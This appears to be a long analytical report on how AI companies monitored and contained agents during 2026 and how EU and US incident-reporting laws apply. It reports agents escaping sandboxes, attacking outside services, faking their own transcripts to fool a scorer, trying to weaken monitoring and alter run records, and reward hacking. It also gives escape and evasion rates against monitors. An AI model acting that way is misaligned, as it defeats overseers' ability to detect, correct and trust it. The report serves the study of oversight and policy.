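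OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. A shutdown mechanism is much easier to test than a monitor. Staff can trigger it on a harmless run at any time and measure how long the run takes to stop, without having to guess what a future escape will look like.

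OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs it covers, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The added expense gives a company an ongoing reason not to monitor work that seems safe, and OpenAI had left the July tests out of its monitoring.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises doubt about how much spending on monitoring achieves, because the monitors rely partly on chains of thought, and research by Anthropic and others has shown that these do not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions by lying in their reasoning.

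### Blocking an attempt before it runs

A time limit for people to respond cannot help when an agent escapes with a single command. OpenAI wrote in August that preventing such incidents would take safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Anthropic's main new measure that month was a live monitor that works this fast. It blocks a suspected escape attempt before it runs, then ends the task. The monitor also reacts to aggressive probing of the test environment and to unexpected internet access.

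Anthropic paused its internal hacking evaluations until this was in place. The main advantage is that the attempt has already failed by the time a person investigates, so it matters much less whether they take three minutes or three hours. The drawback is that a false alarm also ends a run before anyone can correct it. This is tolerable in a test, which staff can repeat, but much less so for an agent halfway through a week of useful work. Anthropic's announcement does not include a false alarm rate.

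Using such a monitor during training could teach the model to evade the monitor instead of teaching it not to attempt escapes. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, and if the monitor ends every escape attempt it notices, only the attempts it misses can still earn a reward. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid creating this incentive. It had paused its riskier training for several weeks while it built this version. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still awaiting human review or an improved monitor.

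In the spring, Anthropic had already discovered a related mistake, in which a fraction of its training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Developers try hard to avoid this, because a model that learns which thoughts are penalised may stop writing them down but still act on them. Anthropic traced the error to several wrong settings and added technical protections. The reliability of a monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on the training that shaped that reasoning, so such an error can weaken oversight long after it is corrected.

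Monitoring during training sometimes led Anthropic to act early. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks responsible.

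In other cases, people overruled correct flags. Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks that allowed cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers were probably under pressure, because the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. OpenAI's 30-minute limit also puts people under pressure, but at least its rule makes stopping the default when they cannot decide.

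### Anthropic's tests of its own monitors

The most informative public evidence on how well routine monitoring works comes from Anthropic's risk reports. In the April update, the company reported testing its monitors on several collections of misbehaviour, which were written by people, produced by models or taken from real internal use. The monitors caught most of the misbehaviour, and Anthropic concluded that the detection rate on individual transcripts was high for most kinds of risk from a coding agent.

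An outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The tester's best strategy almost always got past the monitors. Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses but did not publish the details. It believed the model was unlikely to exploit them unless told about them, partly because the model did not mention them when asked to guess. It conceded that its safeguards relied significantly on secrecy.

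That reliance is reasonable against a model that gets into trouble by accident while doing its job, since it has no reason to look for gaps. As Anthropic itself points out, it offers less protection against a model that has learned about the gaps, for example from earlier training data that someone had tampered with.

Anthropic also planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's ordinary traffic to test whether the later filtering would bring them to a human reviewer. Four reached a reviewer. This is the right kind of test because it covers more of the chain than the first monitor alone, but with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had not tested the whole chain against transcripts designed to evade it, nor measured how well its staff investigate the cases they receive.

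The most important warning in the update was that the system did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, although Anthropic kept records that would allow a later investigation. One of the incidents that the company eventually found had already happened in an evaluation by then, and the others happened later. The update was accurate about the gap in coverage and about the records, which made the look-back searches possible.

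Anthropic argues that missing some attempts may be tolerable because a model that would attack once would probably attack again, and detecting any one attempt would expose the tendency. If a model has 1,000 equally good opportunities and decides independently each time, the chance that it attacks exactly once, rather than never or more than once, is at most about 37%. The chance peaks when the model takes one opportunity in a thousand on average.

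The calculation is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. In that example, the chance of no attempt is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Among models that attack at all, about 58% would attack exactly once. The argument works better for a model that misbehaves often. It also assumes that each decision to attack is independent of the others, so it is of little use for a system that waits for its best chance. Anthropic accordingly treats this monitoring as a defence against harm that the company can undo.

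Four months later, in August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaving models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes safeguards as "likely" to prevent catastrophe from problems the company knows about, or from most hidden ones that appear only in certain situations. They would be only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had a hidden harmful tendency that affected all its behaviour. Anthropic considers such a tendency very unlikely, but acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

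Outside checks on these judgements are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the disclosures reassuring on balance, provided that the company had not left out the worst. There is also no settled standard. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring AI systems in use, considered validated methods to be still at an early stage.

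### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Even an honest and well-staffed monitoring system depends on having evidence to examine. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the word "monitorability" for how much one can tell about what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that remain poorly understood.

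An earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, was fairly hopeful. It found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning tended to make a model easier to monitor. But the paper warned that new training methods might change these findings. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts inside and outside the companies, and expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless somebody intervened.

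By December the institute had measurements from testing models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A monitor can read a model's plan only if the model has to write it down, so a model that can work out more without writing leaves less to read. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not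 show how often they would do this without being told to.

The institute also asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release copy of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models had done so in less than 15% of theirs, and another recent model, which the institute did not name, did so in 32%.

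The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The copy tested also lacked the public product's safeguards, and the monitor would have had more evidence if it had read the model's reasoning. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated series of actions. These caveats cast less doubt on the trend than on the 45% itself, and the tests come closer than any company's figures to measuring a detection rate for escapes by current models.

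Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with it.

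The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A company that leaves its monitoring unchanged can therefore expect to detect less with each new model, even if its alert procedures work perfectly.

### When a model suspects a test

Much of the confidence in a new model comes from watching it in tests before release. This works best if the model behaves the same in tests as in real work. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In one of the institute's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

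Suppose testers run 1,000 tests and see no misconduct. If the model does not distinguish tests from real work, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking, and its true rate of misconduct in such situations could still be as high as about 7%.

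This worst case is probably far too pessimistic. A model can reason about whether it is in a test and still act the same either way, as Anthropic asks Claude to. It was also sensible for Mythos 5.2 to consider the possibility, because it was in a test. But the 96% figure alone is not enough to determine where the true value lies between 0.3% and 7%.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the model's internal activity appears to connect its awareness of being evaluated to a choice it makes. By that measure, Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

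It is unclear whether tests make models look better or worse than they are in ordinary work. The usual fear is that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being watched. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the example of a model that cooperates in tests but gathers credentials and resists shutdown in use. Yet some of the models that attacked real systems in summer 2026 had wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. Such a model could therefore behave worse in tests than in ordinary work, where nothing suggests an exercise.

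Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after the incident in the institute's own evaluation, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being tested. Better scores alone cannot settle this, because either cause would produce them.

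Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it as important evidence even when the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Monitoring real work also avoids part of the problem. Anthropic cites its staff's everyday use of a model as its main check on whether tests have misled the company, but that check depends on the same monitors and covers only situations that have come up so far.

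### Several independent layers

The companies reply that they do not depend on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes training models to behave well, confining them in sandboxes, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what remains. Anthropic adopted a similar position after the July incidents. If a model learns to reveal less in its reasoning, the sandbox still limits what it can reach. OpenAI also says it has designed its network controls so that no single break-in gives a model unauthorised internet access.

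One result from Anthropic directly supports this reply. The company deliberately trained a model to put faults into code only under particular conditions, then ran its usual pre-release audit, which missed the problem. Its routine monitors detected the harmful behaviour because they track what a model does in use, so nobody has to guess in advance which conditions will trigger it. This was a single exercise, and Anthropic notes that the model had not learned to conceal what it was doing.

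Other layers overlap more than they appear to in the list. Audits and monitors both rely on the chain of thought, so both get weaker if models stop writing it or if it stops reflecting their reasoning. Both also rely heavily on AI models from the same company. IAPS points out that developers have used models to debug the systems that evaluate them, which would give a badly behaved model a chance to sabotage its own test. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would let the defences improve along with the threat, but any weakness the models share would affect several layers at once.

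Anthropic has checked whether Claude is too lenient when it monitors other copies of Claude or grades their work. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and found few cases where Claude had missed something important and no sign of deliberate favouritism. They also set up scenarios that might lead a monitor to overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, and saw nothing worrying. Anthropic acknowledges that these scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

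The sandbox depends least on what a model writes or believes, and both companies have strengthened theirs since July. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the laboratories tightened containment quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The escape of 20 September only partly fits that description, because OpenAI's monitor detected it within 15 minutes, while the sandbox and the automatic shutdown failed.

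## What the law requires and what outside investigators can see

Most of what the public knows about oversight inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. A law can require them to report an escape, and an outside investigator can check their account against the records. The European Union and several American states have passed reporting laws, but these often don't cover an attempt that hurts nobody. The fullest outside investigation so far took place at OpenAI, but its terms excluded how well the company had watched its agents.

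### Article 14: understand, override, stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what an overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour
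- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

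The stop button is the item most relevant to escapes. It is meant to prevent exactly the kind of failure that occurred on 20 September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. But Article 14 did not apply to that run, and does not yet apply to any system. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

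Even then, Article 14 will not apply to a model confined in a laboratory. The law firm Garrigues gives education and employment as examples of Annex III uses, and the list also includes credit scoring. The drafters had in mind software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter or recommends that a bank clerk refuse a loan. A model that practises hacking in a sandbox is not being used for either purpose.

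### Can a rule make people better at watching?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, makes the strongest objection to rules like Article 14. Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency can point to the person overseeing a system as a safeguard, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

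Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that choice and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both.

The experiments on radar operators and baggage screeners support the first half of his argument, and OpenAI's experience in June supports the second. Staff had the power to stop the run on 27 June, which would have satisfied a rule that merely required a human with a stop button, but they advised letting it continue.

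Defenders of oversight duties can reply that these duties make someone responsible even if the overseer can make mistakes. If a company must be able to stop a system, someone has to build the mechanism for doing so and answer for it when it fails. Article 14 also places its main design duty on the system's maker, which makes it harder to blame the employee overseeing it. Reporting duties create a record that regulators or courts can use later.

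This reply works best for duties that an outsider can check. An outsider can time a shutdown or confirm that a report arrived, but can hardly check whether overseers "stay aware of automation bias". Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". It doesn't explicitly require measurements, but a regulator could interpret that word as requiring them, such as a count of how many planted cases the overseers catch. That would answer much of Green's objection.

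### European rules for the most capable models

A different part of the AI Act does reach frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply, turns that phrase into deadlines for a first report:

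| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

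A reasonable suspicion of an incident is enough to start the reporting period. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or that the model bypassed.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category well, but a failed escape attempt would not. The code calls a failed attempt a "near miss", which companies report only as supporting data about a serious incident that did happen. If a network block stops an agent from escaping, the company can keep the attempt private. This is unfortunate, because failed attempts give warning with the least harm.

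It is also unclear how far the Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act begins to apply once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. On that reading, the Act would cover the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its employees, but not a model still being tested.

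The July incident is hard to classify because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An escape that involved only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act.

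The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office sent them after finding the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient. It also reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

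Two lesser-known cases show how much reporting depends on a company's own judgement of what is serious. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. In the other incident, known as RubyGems, OpenAI had filed no formal report when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

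A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident could report it anyway. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model trained with less falls outside it, however capable. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

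1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

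Only the last kind can apply before there is a victim. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the conditions for this kind to the Hugging Face break-in and find that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The exception for tests probably does not apply, since nobody designed ExploitGym to elicit an attack on a real business. But deception is hard to define, and the link to a catastrophe is even harder to show when nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

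They were writing in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. The faking makes deception easier to argue. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, so a lawyer could call the faking cheating on a test rather than subverting oversight.

The other break-ins of 2026 fit the definition even less well. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude did not try to hide what it did. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 disguised its activity, but misled members of the public, not its developer. Based on the public facts, California probably could not have demanded a report on any of them.

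New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours and the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. California allows 15 days for reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York will therefore receive reports of the same small set of events as California, but sooner.

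Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits cannot interrupt an escape, but an auditor could ask why staff closed an alert, or which runs had no monitor, before anyone is hurt.

| Rule | Would a company have to report an escape attempt during its own testing? |
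|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | No. It governs the design of high-risk systems and applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU code of practice | Yes, within 5 days, if the attempt causes a serious breach and the Act covers the model. A failed attempt needs no report of its own |
| California SB 53 | Only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involves deception that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The usual deadline is 15 days |
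| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California, within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |

A less noticed provision of SB 53 may matter more for confinement. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that took this seriously would describe its models' failed escape attempts in the summaries.

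The public would not see the summaries or the incident reports, because California's public records law does not apply to either. An incident report needs to include little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly overview of the incidents it has reviewed.

### The clock starts when somebody notices

The European code's deadlines for a first report start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's start at discovery. This is reasonable, since a company can't report what it doesn't know about, but it means the law does little about the longest delays of 2026. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January and went unnoticed until August, so no reporting deadline was running during those months.

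If the code's five-day rule had applied to the three incidents that Anthropic identified by 24 July, a first report would have been due by 29 July. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, so it would have missed the deadline by a day if publication had been its first report. A less careful company that had the same 141,006 runs but never searched them would not have had to report anything, and would have appeared to have a better record.

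The rules therefore give companies at least a small incentive not to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments. If a company has a duty to disclose only when it carries out an assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by assessing less. They suggest minimum requirements, along with anonymous and combined reports, so that developers who find problems do not suffer for it. They would also base reporting on whether an event was unexpected or exposed a security failure, rather than on whether it caused harm.

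The European code partly addresses this. Its signatories promise to track incidents throughout a model's life, make it easier for outsiders to report them, and check sources such as police and media reports. The code does not require them to run a monitor on every test, which OpenAI was not doing in July.

### Forty-four incidents at four companies

METR, the non-profit evaluator whose staff took part in the OpenAI investigation, had already received access to confidential information and the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to cover their tracks.

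The number of incidents does not show how often they happen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from published documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. A company that watched closely and reported frankly would contribute more incidents than one that did neither. The collection does show that the leading developers were familiar with such behaviour months before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

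METR's main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

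The July incident came two months later and fits this judgement fairly well. The agents were not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI's staff had started their runs, but nobody there knew that about 1,200 of them were working together. Once responders investigated in earnest on 19 July, they began stopping the runs the same day. But METR's reassurance applies only once there is an "active investigation", and for most of July nobody was investigating.

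The report also drew on the METR researcher's attack on Anthropic's monitors. The attack succeeded with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught it almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model's equivalent of those notes is its chain of thought, so METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. METR made that judgment in the spring, when the leading models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks. The UK institute's December measurements make it less safe to rely on.

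### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, METR described what a proper investigation of a misbehaving agent would need, and thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its 29 July agreement with OpenAI gave it some of what it had described.

| What METR wanted for investigators | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
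| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

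OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while a private version had more than a hundred. It also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators needed that access because of the volume of text. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, and many were longer, a person reading at normal speed would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been used for about 5% of the agents under investigation.

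The results were often poor. The analysing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no instance of the model lying to them but could not rule it out. They also concede that no other method was feasible in the time.

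### Was it independent?

Critics say that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. The chosen dates excluded the takeover of a research cluster on 19 July and most of the warnings in May and June, the episodes that reveal most about OpenAI's oversight. The investigators did not have access to the research model, so they could not test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some critics also object to the word "independent", because OpenAI could redact the report and can decline to invite the same people next time. They would prefer investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash.

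OpenAI asked the investigators back twice after they had pointed out gaps in the data, and each visit changed their conclusions. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their findings, except where the report notes otherwise. They consider it very valuable to bring in outsiders while a company is still working out what happened, and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

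METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outside investigators. They write that this pressure affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators showed independence where they could. OpenAI had said that its agents attacked Hugging Face to steal test solutions, but the investigators published a different explanation. Their report is better evidence of what the agents did than anything a company has produced alone. It contains almost nothing about how well OpenAI watched those agents, because the agreement excluded the subject.

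The European code defines an "independent external" party as one that reaches its conclusions free of the company's control and has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. METR would meet the financial requirement more easily than the others because it took no fee. The company's right to redact gives it some control over what the public learns, even if the redactions don't change METR's conclusions.

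The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without a company's invitation, and it decides what to examine and publish. Because of this, the public learned that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and seldom checked the recordings of its drivers. In the OpenAI case, the comparable question is who advised on 27 June that the run could continue, and on what grounds. The investigators' seven questions did not cover this, and OpenAI did not answer it in its own report.
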